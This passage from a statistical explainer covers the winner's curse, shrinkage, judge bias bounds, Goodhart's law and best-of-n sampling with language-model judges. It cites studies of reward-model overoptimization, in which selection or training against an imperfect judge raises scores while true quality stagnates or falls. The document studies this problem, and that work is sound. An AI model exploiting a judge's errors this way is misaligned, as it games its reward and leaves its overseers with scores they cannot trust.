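The size of the winner's curse also depends on whether the candidates answer the same questions. Viakhirev and colleagues compared eight ways of running one language model, using 64 questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. When each candidate answered a separate set of eight questions, the winner's score was 21.4 points above its true accuracy. When every candidate answered all 64, the gap was 3.5 points. Having eight times as many questions per candidate would by itself reduce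 the noise by a factor of 2.8. Sharing questions also helps because an unusually hard set lowers every candidate's score together, which doesn't change who wins. For the same reason, the noise in the formula should include only what differs between candidates. The shared design requires eight times as many answers, so it suits a developer who is short of questions rather than computing time.

### When the candidates resemble each other

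When candidates make the same mistakes on the same questions, their scores have similar noise, so the winner's score overstates its quality less. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Pipeline Selection* (2026) measured this overstatement for prompts. The study recorded which test questions each of 105 to 111 prompts got right on three text-classification tasks, using two small language models. It then simulated picking the best of N prompts on m questions, with N from 1 to 100 and m from 20 to 200. The overstatement grew with N and shrank roughly as 1/√m. It reached 8.8 points with 100 prompts and 100 questions on Subj, a task that asks whether a sentence is subjective or objective.

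By two estimates, the whole pool of prompts behaved like only 1.5 to 3.5 independent candidates. Prompts written by a language model were the most alike, with 100 of them equivalent to about 2 to 4 independent ones, compared with 14 to 24 for hand-written prompts or paraphrases. The paper's comparison of corrections suggests that correlation reduces the overstatement, although the paper says correlation inflates it. A correction that treated all prompts as independent subtracted so much that it was worse than no correction.

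However, the effective number of candidates, 3.5, doesn't fit the expected-maximum table. A score on 100 questions marked right or wrong has a standard deviation of at most 5 points, so an overstatement of 8.8 points is at least 1.76 standard deviations. According to the table, an overstatement that large takes about 16 independent candidates. The estimates are good evidence that the prompts were very similar, but a developer who put 3.5 into the formula would underestimate the winner's curse on Subj.

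The study also considered how to divide a fixed number of evaluations between more prompts and more questions. On tasks where the prompts were already close to the highest achievable accuracy, nearly all the evaluations should go to more questions. On a task with room for improvement, trying more prompts kept helping even though they were so similar.

### How often the best candidate wins

Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to: The Optimizer's Curse*, show how the winner's curse depends on the gaps between candidates. They simulated three options with evenly spaced true values. The original paper had made the curse look much smaller. For a gap of one noise standard deviation, it reported an overstatement of 0.22 instead of 0.54.

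| Gap between neighbours (noise standard deviations) | Chance that the best option wins | Overstatement (noise standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 0.85 |
| 0.4 | 50% | 0.78 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.54 |
| 2 | 92% | 0.21 |
| 3 | 98% | 0.07 |

Selection loss, by contrast, is largest when the options differ moderately in quality. It is zero when they are equal, because there is no wrong choice, and close to zero when they are far apart, because the best one nearly always wins.

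Many leaderboards are near the top of this table. *The Leaderboard Lottery* used data modelled on the Open LLM Leaderboard v2, a public ranking of freely downloadable models. When the researchers redrew the test prompts, the reported winner was truly the best model only 0 to 58% of the time. Their 95% confidence sets, which are lists of models that will include the true best at least 95% of the time, contained 8 to 35 models. Xu and colleagues found something similar on SWE-bench Verified, where 13 of the 173 models were in a top group that the test couldn't separate. The record on that benchmark rose 13 times during 2025, and seven of those increases were smaller than 0.9 points, the estimated amount by which the current leaders' scores are overstated.

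More data and wider gaps between models can produce a clear winner. *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (2024) applied a confidence set to Chatbot Arena's pairwise votes, and the set contained only one model. That method assumes that the published entries are all the candidates, but Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) report in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that a few companies privately tested several variants on Chatbot Arena before choosing which to publish.

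### Shrinkage

Since only a share h of a candidate's lead is real on average, the natural correction is to keep only that share. Statisticians call this shrinkage:

estimated quality = average score + h × (candidate's score − average score)

In the example with 16 prompts, a winner's score of 78.9% shrinks to 70 + 0.36 × 8.9 = 73.2%, which matches its true accuracy on average. This Bayesian estimate combines the score with a prior, an assumption made before scoring about how quality varies among candidates. The formula doesn't include the number of candidates, so two winners with the same score get the same estimate. A winner from 1,000 prompts will usually have a higher score than a winner from four, and shrinkage takes more points off it only because its score is higher.

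When every candidate has the same h and the same prior, shrinkage moves all the scores towards the average without changing their order. The developer therefore picks the same prompt but reports a lower score for it.

The choice can change when some scores are noisier than others. Suppose prompt A scores 80% on 25 questions and prompt B scores 75% on 400, with the same average and spread of quality as before. Then h is 9/73 for A and 9/13 for B, which gives estimates of 71.2% for A and 73.5% for B. B is the better choice despite scoring 5 points lower. The order can also change when the candidates come from groups with different averages, such as experts' prompts and random edits.

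Shrinkage can also favour keeping what is already in use. Let μ be the average true effect of a proposed change, s the spread of those effects and e the standard deviation of the noise in a measured gain. Hu and Tang show that, with independent noise, a developer should accept the top-scoring change only if its measured gain exceeds −μe²/s². If changes lower performance by 2 points on average, s is 3 and e is 4, the threshold is 3.6 points. A measured gain of 3 points is then more likely to be a lucky result for a harmful change than a real improvement. If changes have no effect on average, the threshold is zero. The rule is designed for a single decision, and it did not beat keeping the top scorer in Hu and Tang's repeated self-improvement loops.

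To use any of this, a developer needs an estimate of h. One way to get it is to take the variance of the candidates' scores and subtract the noise variance, which can be calculated from the results on individual questions. When Hu and Tang used this estimate to shrink the winners' leads on 16-question tests, the average lead came within 0.6 points of the average on fresh questions. Without shrinkage, it was off by 5 points. But estimates from a single run varied widely, because it is hard to estimate the spread of quality from a few candidates.

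The prior can also have the wrong shape. *Overcoming the winner's curse* (2024), from Amazon, shows that Bayesian estimates remove the overstatement from A/B tests (randomised comparisons of two versions of a product) when the prior is right. Andrews and colleagues tested the effect of a wrong prior, using estimates of how much a neighbourhood raises children's later income. The usual method assumes that neighbourhood effects follow a normal distribution, which fitted the data imperfectly. The method reduced the winner's curse, but its intervals contained the true value only 1% of the time in the worst region and a little over 80% in the best. Shrinkage should therefore work worst at the extremes of a distribution, where winners come from, and best in the middle.

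### What fresh test data removes

A developer can avoid choosing a prior by scoring the winner again on new questions. The noise in the new score did not affect the selection, so the new score is correct on average. In the example, the winner's score would fall from 78.9% to about 73.2%.

If the test questions must come from the original 100, fewer are left for choosing, so an unbiased estimate of the winner's accuracy comes with a worse choice. Choosing on 50 questions and testing on the other 50 raises the noise in the choice from 4 points to 5.7, and the winner's true accuracy falls from 73.2% to 72.5% on average. Andrews and colleagues found a larger loss in their job-training simulations, where choosing a site on half the data reduced its average benefit by over 25%. It is usually better to choose with all the existing questions and collect new ones for the winner alone. *Towards Reliable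 LLM Evaluation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) builds a reporting method around repeated splits between choosing and testing.

A fresh score is also noisy. On another 100 questions, the winner's score in the example has a margin of error of about 8 points. Hu and Tang scored both the original and the final instructions on 64 fresh questions. This removed the average error in the measured improvement, but individual estimates were still off by about 6 points.

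Retesting the winner doesn't improve the choice. The developer now knows that the prompt's true score is about 73%, but the best of the 16 prompts is still 2.1 points better on average. Retesting the top five and choosing among them would close part of that gap. But the new scores would have helped pick the winner, so its score would be too high again, and an unbiased estimate would need a third set of questions.

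All of this depends on B being zero. A fresh score from the same judge has new noise but the same B, and a winner's B tends to be high because a favourable bias made it more likely to win. If the winner's score falls from 79% to 76% on new questions, about 3 points were probably luck, but the remaining 76% could be all quality, or 72% quality and 4 points from the judge's preference for bullet points.

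Shrinkage has the same limit. If a developer estimates h by subtracting the noise variance from the variance of scores, the variance of Q + B remains, so the estimate counts stable bias as quality. The more consistently a judge favours certain candidates, the higher the estimate of h and the less shrinkage corrects their scores.

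## How large the error from a systematic bias can become

Once a developer has averaged away the noise, each candidate's score is its quality plus the judge's bias, Q + B. If no candidate's bias exceeds some limit in either direction, the selection loss can't exceed twice that limit, however many candidates there are. Without such a limit, the loss depends on how much the candidates differ in quality, how often the judge makes very large errors, and whether it makes them mostly on bad candidates.

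### When every bias is below a limit

Suppose no candidate's bias is larger than b in either direction. The first section derived the inequality selection loss ≤ error(winner) − error(best), and without noise the errors are just the biases. The winner's bias is at most b and the best candidate's is at least −b, so

selection loss ≤ b − (−b) = 2b

If a judge is never wrong by more than 3 points, the candidate it scores highest is at most 6 points worse than the best one, however many candidates the developer compares. The loss comes close to 6 only when the judge underrates the best candidate by about 3 points and overrates the winner by about 3. For example, if their true qualities are 80 and 74.1, errors of 3 points give them scores of 77 and 77.1, and the worse candidate wins. The winner's score exceeds its true quality by no more than the judge's maximum error, which is 3 points here.

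Bias that all candidates share doesn't change their ranking, so a tighter limit on the loss is the largest bias in the pool minus the smallest. The three prompts in the first section's example had biases of 1, 7 and 1, which limits the loss to 6 points (the actual loss was 4). A judge whose bias only adds points, such as a bonus of 0 to 3 for length, can cause a loss of at most 3 points.

The same argument applies to leaderboards that rank candidates by pairwise verdicts. Suppose a judge never picks one of two equally good candidates more than 70% of the time. In the Bradley-Terry model, the judge's biases toward any two candidates then differ by at most ln(0.7/0.3), or 0.85, so the winner's true strength is at most 0.85 below the best candidate's. An unbiased judge would therefore prefer the best candidate to the winner at most 70% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave markdown an 88% win rate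 in Soumik's test, and if that held for every pair, the limit would be 88%. Separate biases add up on the Bradley-Terry scale, so a candidate that benefits from two biases, each enough to produce a 70% win rate alone, would beat an equally good rival 84% of the time.

It is hard to find b because the limit has to hold for every candidate, including strange answers that nobody has tested. If a judge with a scale of 1 to 10 gives a single worthless answer full marks, b is 9, and a guarantee of losing no more than 18 points is useless on that scale. Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, prove a related guarantee for best-of-n sampling, measured against the best answer the model could produce. As n grows, their limit levels off at b times a factor of at least 2, which is larger when the model rarely produces the top answers. For very large n, the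 simple limit of 2b is at least as tight, since the pool then almost certainly contains the best answer.

### When quality and bias both follow normal distributions

The worst case occurs only if the judge's harshest error happens to fall on the best candidate. We can calculate the average case by assuming that quality and bias are independent and normally distributed across the candidates, and measuring everything from the pool's average. This is the previous section's model with bias in place of noise, so the winner's average lead in score is again the expected maximum times the spread of scores, √(quality variance + bias variance). Quality and bias contribute to that lead in proportion to their variances.

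To see why the lead divides this way, let k be the bias variance divided by the variance of scores. The covariance of B − kS with S is the bias variance minus k times the variance of scores, which is zero. Normal variables with zero covariance are independent, so choosing a candidate for its high S leaves the average of B − kS at zero. The winner's average bias is therefore k times its lead:

winner's average bias = expected maximum × bias variance / spread of scores

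The rest of the lead is quality. Hu and Tang equate this split with the breeder's equation, which predicts how much of the selected parents' advantage their offspring will inherit.

The winner's average quality is the expected maximum times quality variance / spread of scores, while the truly best candidate's is the expected maximum times the quality spread. Dividing the first by the second gives the share of the attainable gain that selection keeps:

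share of gain kept = 1 / √(1 + r²), where r = bias spread / quality spread

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) gives the same expression for the correlation between a measure and the goal it stands for. The correlation between a judge's noise-free scores and true quality in a particular pool is therefore also the share of the gain that selection keeps, so a correlation of 0.8 means losing 20% of the gain.

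The next table applies the formulas to 100 candidates, whose expected maximum is 2.51, and a judge whose bias has a spread of 0.3.

| Quality spread | r | Best candidate's quality | Winner's quality | Winner's bias | Share of gain lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 2.51 | 2.40 | 0.22 | 4% |
| 0.3 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 29% |
| 0.1 | 3 | 0.25 | 0.08 | 0.71 | 68% |

The judge is the same in every row. Its bias loses almost none of the possible gain when the candidates differ widely, but two thirds of it when they are nearly equal. Nearly equal candidates are common, such as checkpoints from the same training run, small edits to one prompt, or the top few models on a leaderboard. A judge's correlation with human ratings on a varied test set does not show how well it will perform on such candidates. In the table, that correlation is 0.96 for the first pool and 0.32 for the last.

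The loss, in points of quality, is 0.11 in the first row, 0.22 in the second and 0.17 in the third. As with noise, it is largest when the candidates differ moderately. Whatever the quality spread, the loss is at most about 0.30 × expected maximum × bias spread, and it reaches this limit when the quality spread is about 0.79 times the bias spread. In this example the limit is 0.23. The developer overestimates the winner by more when the candidates are nearly equal. In the last row the winner scores 0.79 above the average candidate, and nine tenths of that apparent improvement is bias.

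The share lost is the same for any number of candidates, but the winner's bias and quality both grow with the expected maximum. Increasing the last pool from 100 candidates to 1,000 adds 0.21 to the winner's bias and 0.02 to its quality. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) reports a similar pattern in code, where the gap between the judge's pass rate and the true pass rate grew from 0.20 to 0.588 as the number of candidates rose from 1 to 16, while true quality barely changed.

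In this model, adding candidates never lowers the winner's average quality, but scores become less informative towards the top. In the first pool, the correlation between score and quality is 0.96 overall but 0.72 among the top 1% of scorers. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that the correlation among selected candidates falls very slowly to zero as the selected fraction shrinks. They connect this to Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, call the normally distributed case "benign" because average quality keeps rising even as the correlation disappears.

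### A small bonus for half the candidates

Some biases depend on a yes-or-no feature, such as whether an answer uses markdown or whether a model belongs to the judge's family. Suppose the judge adds 0.3 quality spreads to the scores of half the candidates, and the two halves are equally good on average.

With one candidate from each half, the difference in quality has a standard deviation of √2, so the favoured candidate wins with probability Φ(0.3/√2), or 58%, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The probabilities for larger pools can be computed numerically.

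| Candidates | Favoured half's share of winners | Average selection loss (quality spreads) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 58% | 0.01 |
| 100 | 68% | 0.03 |
| 10,000 | 76% | 0.04 |

The bonus matters more in larger pools because winners come from further out in the distribution. Shifting a normal curve by 0.3 multiplies its height at a score of x by e^(0.3x − 0.045). Near the average, the two groups are about equally common. At a score of 2.7, typical of a winner from 100 candidates, the favoured group is about 2.1 times as common as the other, and at 4.0, typical of a winner from 10,000, it is about 3.2 times as common. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, prove that when two groups' scores have the same spread, the group with the higher average supplies almost every winner once the pool is large enough. The table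 suggests that this can require a very large pool.

The loss in quality is tiny, because the best candidate in the favoured half is usually about as good as the best one overall, so a developer who wants one good answer can ignore a bonus this small. The bonus does matter to a company whose models are in the other half, which supplies only 32% of the winners even though its models are just as good. If quality varied half as much, the same bonus would be 0.6 times the spread in quality, and the favoured half would supply over 80% of the winners among 100 candidates.

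### When the developer knows only an average error

A limit on the bias and the shape of its distribution are both hard to establish. A validation study more often produces an average error. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) work out what such an average can guarantee. They use the root-mean-square error, ε, which is the square root of the judge's average squared error on answers drawn at random from the model. ε can be small even when the judge makes a few huge errors on rare answers, and drawing many answers and keeping the top scorer is an effective way to find those rare answers.

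Let p(y) be the probability that the model produces answer y in one attempt, and Pₙ(y) the probability that best-of-n returns it. Best-of-n can return y only if at least one of the n attempts produced it, so Pₙ(y) ≤ n × p(y). The ratio w(y) = Pₙ(y)/p(y) is therefore at most n.

The second step uses the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, by which the average of a product is at most the product of the two root-mean-squares. The winner's average absolute error is the sum of Pₙ × |error| over all answers, which equals the sum of p × w × |error|. Therefore

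average |error(winner)| ≤ √(Σ p w²) × √(Σ p error²) = √(Σ Pₙ w) × ε ≤ √n × ε

The last step holds because w is at most n and the probabilities Pₙ add up to 1. With 100 answers, the winner's error can be up to ten times the judge's typical error.

Huang and colleagues use an example with three possible answers to show that losses can grow this fast. In a version with ε = 0.05 and n = 100, the model gives the right answer (quality 1) 10% of the time and a flawed answer (quality 0.5) once in 200 attempts. Otherwise its answer is worthless (quality 0). The judge scores the right answer 0.89, the flawed one 1 and the worthless one 0, so best-of-n returns the flawed answer whenever it appears.

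| Answers drawn (n) | Chance that the flawed answer turns up | Average shortfall from the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 0.90 |
| 10 | 5% | 0.35 |
| 40 | 18% | 0.10 |
| 100 | 39% | 0.20 |
| 1,000 | 99% | 0.50 |

Drawing more answers helps at first because the right answer becomes likely to appear. After about 40 answers, drawing more mostly raises the chance of getting the flawed answer. At n = 100, the average shortfall is four times ε, even though the judge's scores are nearly always close to correct.

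The general theorem has the same two parts. It concerns regret, the shortfall from a target such as always giving the right answer, which includes the loss when that answer never appears among the n. Let R be the top of the quality scale, and let C measure how rarely the model produces the target answers (C is 10 if the target is a single answer that the model gives one time in ten). Up to a constant factor, and once n is at least about C × log(R/ε),

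regret ≤ R × C × log(R/ε) / n + √n × ε

The first term falls with n and the second rises. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the best compromise sets n in proportion to ε^(−2/3), which makes the regret proportional to ε^(2/3). Huang and colleagues also prove that no choice of n improves on this in general. For any n, best-of-n has regret of about √n × ε in some cases (capped at the top of the scale) and about ε^(2/3) in others.

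No selection method can guarantee a regret below ¼ × √C × ε, however many answers it draws. This lower bound is proportional to ε, so reducing the judge's error by a factor of eight also reduces the bound by a factor of eight, while the guarantee for best-of-n improves only by a factor of four. Best-of-n can also achieve regret proportional to ε if the model produces every target answer reasonably often and the developer picks n well.

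These are worst cases. If bias is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.3, the winner's average bias among 100 candidates is at most 2.51 × 0.3, or about 0.75, while the √n bound on the error is 3. With 10,000 candidates, the winner's average bias is at most about 1.2, while the bound is 30.

### Rare but very large errors

The normal model and the √n bound differ so much because they allow different numbers of extreme errors. An exact formula in *Whether or Where?* (2026), by Gui, Shao and colleagues, shows which errors matter. Rank all the answers the model might give to a prompt by the judge's score, and let q(u) be the average true quality at position u, where u runs from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top. Then

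average quality of the winner = ∫₀¹ q(u) × n uⁿ⁻¹ du

The factor n uⁿ⁻¹ is the probability density of the highest of n random positions, and it concentrates near 1. With 64 answers, the winner comes from the top 1% of the ranking almost half the time. Adding answers can lower the winner's average quality only if q falls somewhere, meaning some higher-scoring answers are worse than lower-scoring ones.

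If a judge is badly wrong only about the 0.1% of answers it ranks highest, tests with small n will rarely reveal the error. The winner comes from that 0.1% of answers 1% of the time with 10 answers and 63% of the time with 1,000. A developer who tests best-of-10 and then deploys best-of-1,000 has therefore hardly tested the judge on the answers it will usually select.

Whether q falls at the highest scores depends on the tail of the judge's errors. The tail is heavy if the probability of an error above x shrinks more slowly than any exponential in x. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) considers a developer who accepts only candidates above some score and keeps raising the threshold. If error is independent of quality and has a heavy tail, and quality has a sufficiently lighter one, the average quality of the accepted candidates approaches the average of the whole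 pool, so extreme selection is no better than picking at random. The proof needs a slightly stronger definition of "heavy" that still covers the usual examples.

The corresponding result for light-tailed errors is much more encouraging. The average quality of the accepted candidates grows without limit if quality has no upper limit, the error is independent of quality, and the error's tail shrinks faster than any exponential, as a normal distribution's does.

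The difference comes from how strongly a high score indicates quality. Suppose a candidate scores 10 points above average. The judge's error could account for all 10 points, or for 9 of them, with quality adding the last one. If the error is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, an error of 10 is about 13,000 times less likely than an error of 9, so some quality almost certainly contributed. If the error's density falls as 1/x⁴, a higher score is weaker evidence of quality, because an error of 10 is only a third less likely than an error of 9, and an error of 100 is only 4% less likely than an error of 99.

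Exponential tails are the borderline case, because each additional point of error reduces the probability by the same factor. El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that the average quality of the selected models then reaches a plateau as selection gets stricter. If quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the judge adds an exponential error averaging 0.3, their formula puts the plateau at 0.74.

Gui and colleagues proved the corresponding results for best-of-n when quality has an upper limit, and tested them in simulations with up to 512 candidates. With very heavy-tailed errors (Student's t distributions with 2.5 to 6 degrees of freedom), the winner's quality always rose and then fell as n grew. With 30 degrees of freedom, which looks almost normal, it was still rising at 512, although in theory it must eventually return to the average. The tail of a real judge's errors therefore matters only if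 large errors are frequent enough to appear among the number of candidates being compared.

The winner's score can remain modest even as its quality falls back to average. For tails that shrink like e^(−x^θ), *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) shows that the reward from best-of-n grows no faster than about (log n)^(1/θ). Training a model against a heavy-tailed judge is riskier than selecting with one. Kwa and colleagues prove that a trained model can score arbitrarily high while staying very close to the original model and being no better than it.

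The limited evidence on real judges suggests that their errors have light tails. Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models. The larger one's scores on 16,000 passages written by a language model looked roughly normal, though its scores on random strings of text were ambiguous. Light-tailed scores suggest, but don't prove, that the errors are light-tailed too. Gui and colleagues checked 65 combinations of reward model and task to see whether the top-scoring eighth of answers was worse than the average answer. This happened in six combinations, all on the same programming task.

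The errors of a judge with a fixed scale can't be heavy-tailed in the strict sense, because no error can exceed the length of the scale. But if many candidates receive full marks, the judge's scores can't distinguish between them. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) analyses the extreme case, a judge that only passes or fails each answer. Once at least one answer passes, the winner is chosen at random from those that passed, so its chance of being correct is the judge's precision, the share of passed answers that are correct. Suppose 20% of answers are correct and the judge passes 90% of those and 10% of the rest. Passed answers then make up 26% of the total, and 69% of them are correct. Selection therefore raises accuracy from 20% to 69%, and generating more answers after one has passed doesn't raise it further.

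Wrongly failing correct answers does much less harm in this setting. If the judge passed only 45% of correct answers and none of the wrong ones, the developer would need more attempts to get a pass, but every answer that passed would be correct.

### When bias and quality are related

A judge's bias is rarely independent of quality. Better answers may also be longer, so a judge that likes length will tend to give them a bonus. If padding replaces substance, the same preference will favour the worse answers. Let ρ be the correlation between bias and quality. If both are normal, the share of the attainable gain that selection keeps is again the correlation between score and quality, which becomes

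share of gain kept = (1 + ρr) / √(1 + r² + 2ρr)

| Correlation between bias and quality (ρ) | Gain kept when r = 0.3 | Gain kept when r = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| −0.9 | 98% | −79% |
| −0.5 | 96% | −19% |
| 0 | 96% | 32% |
| +0.5 | 98% | 69% |
| +0.9 | 99% | 94% |

When quality varies much more than bias, the correlation ρ between them has little effect. With r = 0.3, selection keeps at least 95% of the gain whatever ρ is. A strong negative correlation gives a slightly larger gain than no correlation, because the bias then mostly shrinks the differences between candidates' scores without changing their order.

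When candidates are nearly equal in quality, the correlation ρ between bias and quality can decide whether selection works at all. If ρ is positive, the bias exaggerates real differences, which doesn't harm the choice but makes the winner's score too high. If ρ is negative, the bias can outweigh the difference in quality and reverse the order. The negative percentages in the table mean that the winner is worse on average than a candidate picked at random. This happens whenever ρ is below −1/r, which is possible only if the bias varies more than quality does.

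Majka and El-Mhamdi find that positive covariance between quality and error hurts and negative covariance helps, which seems to contradict the table. They assume that quality varies more than error and ask how good a candidate is once it passes a given high score, so their result applies to selection with a fixed pass mark. Under those conditions, a positive covariance means that more of the score is error. The table instead fixes the number of candidates, as in best-of-n selection. A positive covariance then also spreads the scores out, so the winner has a higher score, which makes up for quality being a smaller share of it.

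A correlation of zero doesn't guarantee safety either, because the size of the errors can depend on quality even if their average doesn't. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which quality follows a standard normal distribution. The judge makes normally distributed errors with a variance of 4 on candidates within one standard deviation of the average, and scores all the others perfectly. Its errors average zero at every level of quality, and their tails are light. Yet as the threshold rises, the average quality of the accepted candidates falls back to the pool's average. Very high scores come almost entirely from mediocre candidates, since only their scores can be far too high.

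Gui and colleagues prove a more general result for errors that are normally distributed, with a spread that depends on the answer's quality. With enough candidates, the winner's quality approaches the level where the spread is largest. If the judge's errors vary most on bad answers, best-of-n therefore chooses bad answers and does worse than a random pick. In one of their simulations, the winner's quality declined with n even though the judge had 83% rank accuracy, which measures how well it orders answers by quality. Ordinary accuracy tests can therefore miss this problem.

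The number of candidates at which selection starts to do harm depends on how much more the judge's scores vary for bad candidates than for good ones. Suppose a judge gives right answers an average score 0.5 higher than wrong ones, but the scores have a spread of 1 for right answers and 1.2 for wrong ones, perhaps because some wrong answers are obvious and others persuasive. With one answer of each kind, the right one wins 63% of the time. With about 100 of each, the expected-maximum table gives the best right answer and the best wrong answer the same score, 2.5 above the average right answer. Beyond that, wrong answers win more often than not, and Yano and colleagues prove that the chance of picking a right one approaches zero as the number of answers grows. Their formula for the crossover gives about 23 answers, which is too low here because it uses the √(2 ln n) approximation.

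The most extreme results occur when the judge's errors have heavy tails and depend on the candidate's quality. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a judge whose errors have the same mean and variance at every level of quality but a heavier tail for worse candidates. As selection becomes stricter, the average quality of the selected candidates falls without limit. In a related example from Majka and El-Mhamdi, the worst candidates receive the largest errors, and quality falls to its minimum. It falls faster when the errors have a lighter tail, which is the opposite of what happens when errors are independent of quality.

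Kwa and colleagues suspect that dependence between errors and true quality is also the main problem in practice. Earlier experiments had found that true quality declined as models were optimised harder against a reward model, a decline that light-tailed, independent errors can't explain. The researchers favour the explanation that the answers a reward model overrates most also tend to have features that make them worse.

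## Best-of-n sampling with an imperfect judge

In best-of-n sampling, the developer keeps the highest-scoring of n answers to a prompt, breaking ties at random. Answers to different prompts are never compared, so the judge only needs to rank answers to the same prompt correctly.

A correlation calculated over many prompts is a poor test of whether a judge can pick the best answer to a single prompt. In the data Landesberg analysed, differences between prompts accounted for 81% of the variance in quality. A judge that scored every answer at its prompt's average quality would therefore have a correlation of √0.81, or 0.90, with true quality. But it would give all n answers to a prompt the same score, so best-of-n would pick one at random.

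### How much of the possible gain a judge recovers

Landesberg tested best-of-4 on 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena. Two of the four answers to each prompt came from Llama 3.3 70B with the same instructions, one from that model with different instructions, and one from the larger Llama 405B. GPT-5 scored each answer separately, and labels supplied with the data served as a proxy for true quality. The main measure is recovery, which is the average gain in quality over a random pick, as a share of the gain from a perfect judge's picks.

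GPT-5 picked the best answer 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% by chance, and recovered 21.0% of the possible gain. That 21.0% is closer to its within-prompt correlation of 0.27 than to its overall correlation of 0.47. Landesberg says teams often find an overall correlation at that level reassuring.

Five judges then scored answers to a sample of 500 prompts.

| Judge | Overall correlation | Within-prompt correlation | Recovery |
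|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% |

Recovery is within 6 percentage points of the within-prompt correlation in every row, as the normal model of quality and bias predicts. GPT-5.2 did far better than the others, so a recovery of 21% does not hold for language-model judges in general. The labels only approximate quality, and a judge that shared their errors would look better than it is.

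The choice of candidates can also make a judge seem more accurate than it is. When Landesberg added a deliberately bad answer to each pool, GPT-5's overall correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82 and its recovery from 21.0% to 67.2%, even though it was no better at telling the original four answers apart.

In ordinary use, one model writes all the candidates, but there is less evidence for that case. In a pilot with four answers by Llama 3.3 70B to each of 24 prompts, GPT-4.1-mini recovered only 2.2% of the possible gain, but 24 prompts are too few for a reliable figure. On 512 mathematics problems with 32 answers each, labeled as correct or incorrect, recovery was 30%.

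### Ties, weak signal and bias

GPT-5 gave both answers the same score in about two thirds of pairs, while the labels tied in only 16.1%. In a sample of 500 prompts, at least two answers tied for the highest score on 99% of the prompts. One reason is that GPT-5's scores changed little with quality. When the labels of two answers to a prompt differed by 10 points out of 100, GPT-5's scores differed by an average of 1.8. GPT-5 used so few distinct scores that a difference this small usually became a tie.

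Asking the judge to compare answers directly recovers some of the information lost in separate scoring. Landesberg had GPT-5 choose the better answer in 7,000 pairs and compared its choices with its separate scores for the same answers. Ties fell from 59.8% to 3.9%, and recovery rose from 21.1% to 61.2%. Where the separate scores had tied but the labels differed, GPT-5 picked the better answer 78.5% of the time. If a tie counts as half right, overall agreement with the labels rose by 20 points, about 15 of them from these formerly tied pairs.

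Landesberg attaches several caveats to this result. Choosing between two answers is easier than choosing among four. The test also inflates recovery by including 500 pairs with a deliberately bad answer, which GPT-5 nearly always judged correctly. In a stricter best-of-4 test that compared every pair, direct comparison did worse than scoring. Recovery fell from 26.2% to 12.3% for GPT-4.1-mini on 100 prompts and from 79.8% to 68.6% for GPT-5 on 40 prompts, and both models used at least twice as many tokens. GPT-5's 79.8% is so far from its 21.0% in the main test that the 40 prompts are unlikely to be representative. In a larger test on 3,741 prompts, recovery instead rose from 20.7% to 51.3% with direct comparison, but almost none of those prompts had all six comparisons. A developer would have to test both methods on the actual task.

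Ties explain only part of the loss. Averaging five of GPT-5's scores for each answer cut ties for first place from 99% of prompts to 29%, but raised the judge's accuracy only from 48.4% to 51.4%. Rescoring just the top two answers when they were close achieved 51.0% with less than half as many calls to the judge. Most of GPT-5's wrong choices therefore came from errors that it repeated each time it scored an answer, or from errors in the labels. Landesberg concluded that coarse scoring didn't fully explain the loss because rounding GPT-5's scores to 20 levels left recovery unchanged. That test can't support the conclusion, because the scores already took only about 20 values.

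Systematic bias (B) includes any repeated error, not just a preference for length or style. For example, a judge that never notices a certain mistake overrates every answer containing it. Landesberg's experiments don't separate such blind spots from stylistic preferences. Doing so would require pairs of answers that differ only in style, like Soumik's padded ones. Adjusting the scores for length raised recovery by an average of 2.6 points across the five judges, but it lowered agreement with the labels on untied pairs by 3.7 points. The adjustment therefore seems to have helped by breaking ties rather than by removing a length bias.

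The cause of the judge's errors matters most when n is large. Breaking ties at random favours no candidate, and independent, normally distributed noise only reduces the gain from selection. Neither makes the chosen answer worse on average as n grows, but a bias towards certain bad answers can.

### Why true quality can rise and then fall

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, gave the classic measurement of this decline. Because human ratings were expensive, a large reward model supplied the "true" quality of each answer. Its preferences also served as training data for smaller reward models, which then acted as judges. As n grew, the judges' scores kept rising, while true quality rose and then fell. Gao and colleagues fitted the gain in true quality with

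gain = d × (α − βd), where d = √(ln n − (n − 1)/n)

The expression under the root is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the distribution of selected answers is from the model's usual distribution. It is the average of ln(n uⁿ⁻¹), where n uⁿ⁻¹ is the density of the winner's position u in the judge's ranking. The constant α sets how fast quality improves at first, and β sets how strongly further selection reduces it. The gain is largest at d = α/(2β).

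The peak is broad because d grows slowly with the number of answers, n. The value of d is 1.2 for 10 answers, 1.9 for 100, 2.4 for 1,000 and 3.2 for 60,000. If the gain is largest at n = 100, the formula gives 86% of that gain at n = 10, 92% at n = 1,000 and 56% at n = 60,000. A developer who draws ten times too many answers would lose little quality but pay ten times as much for computing.

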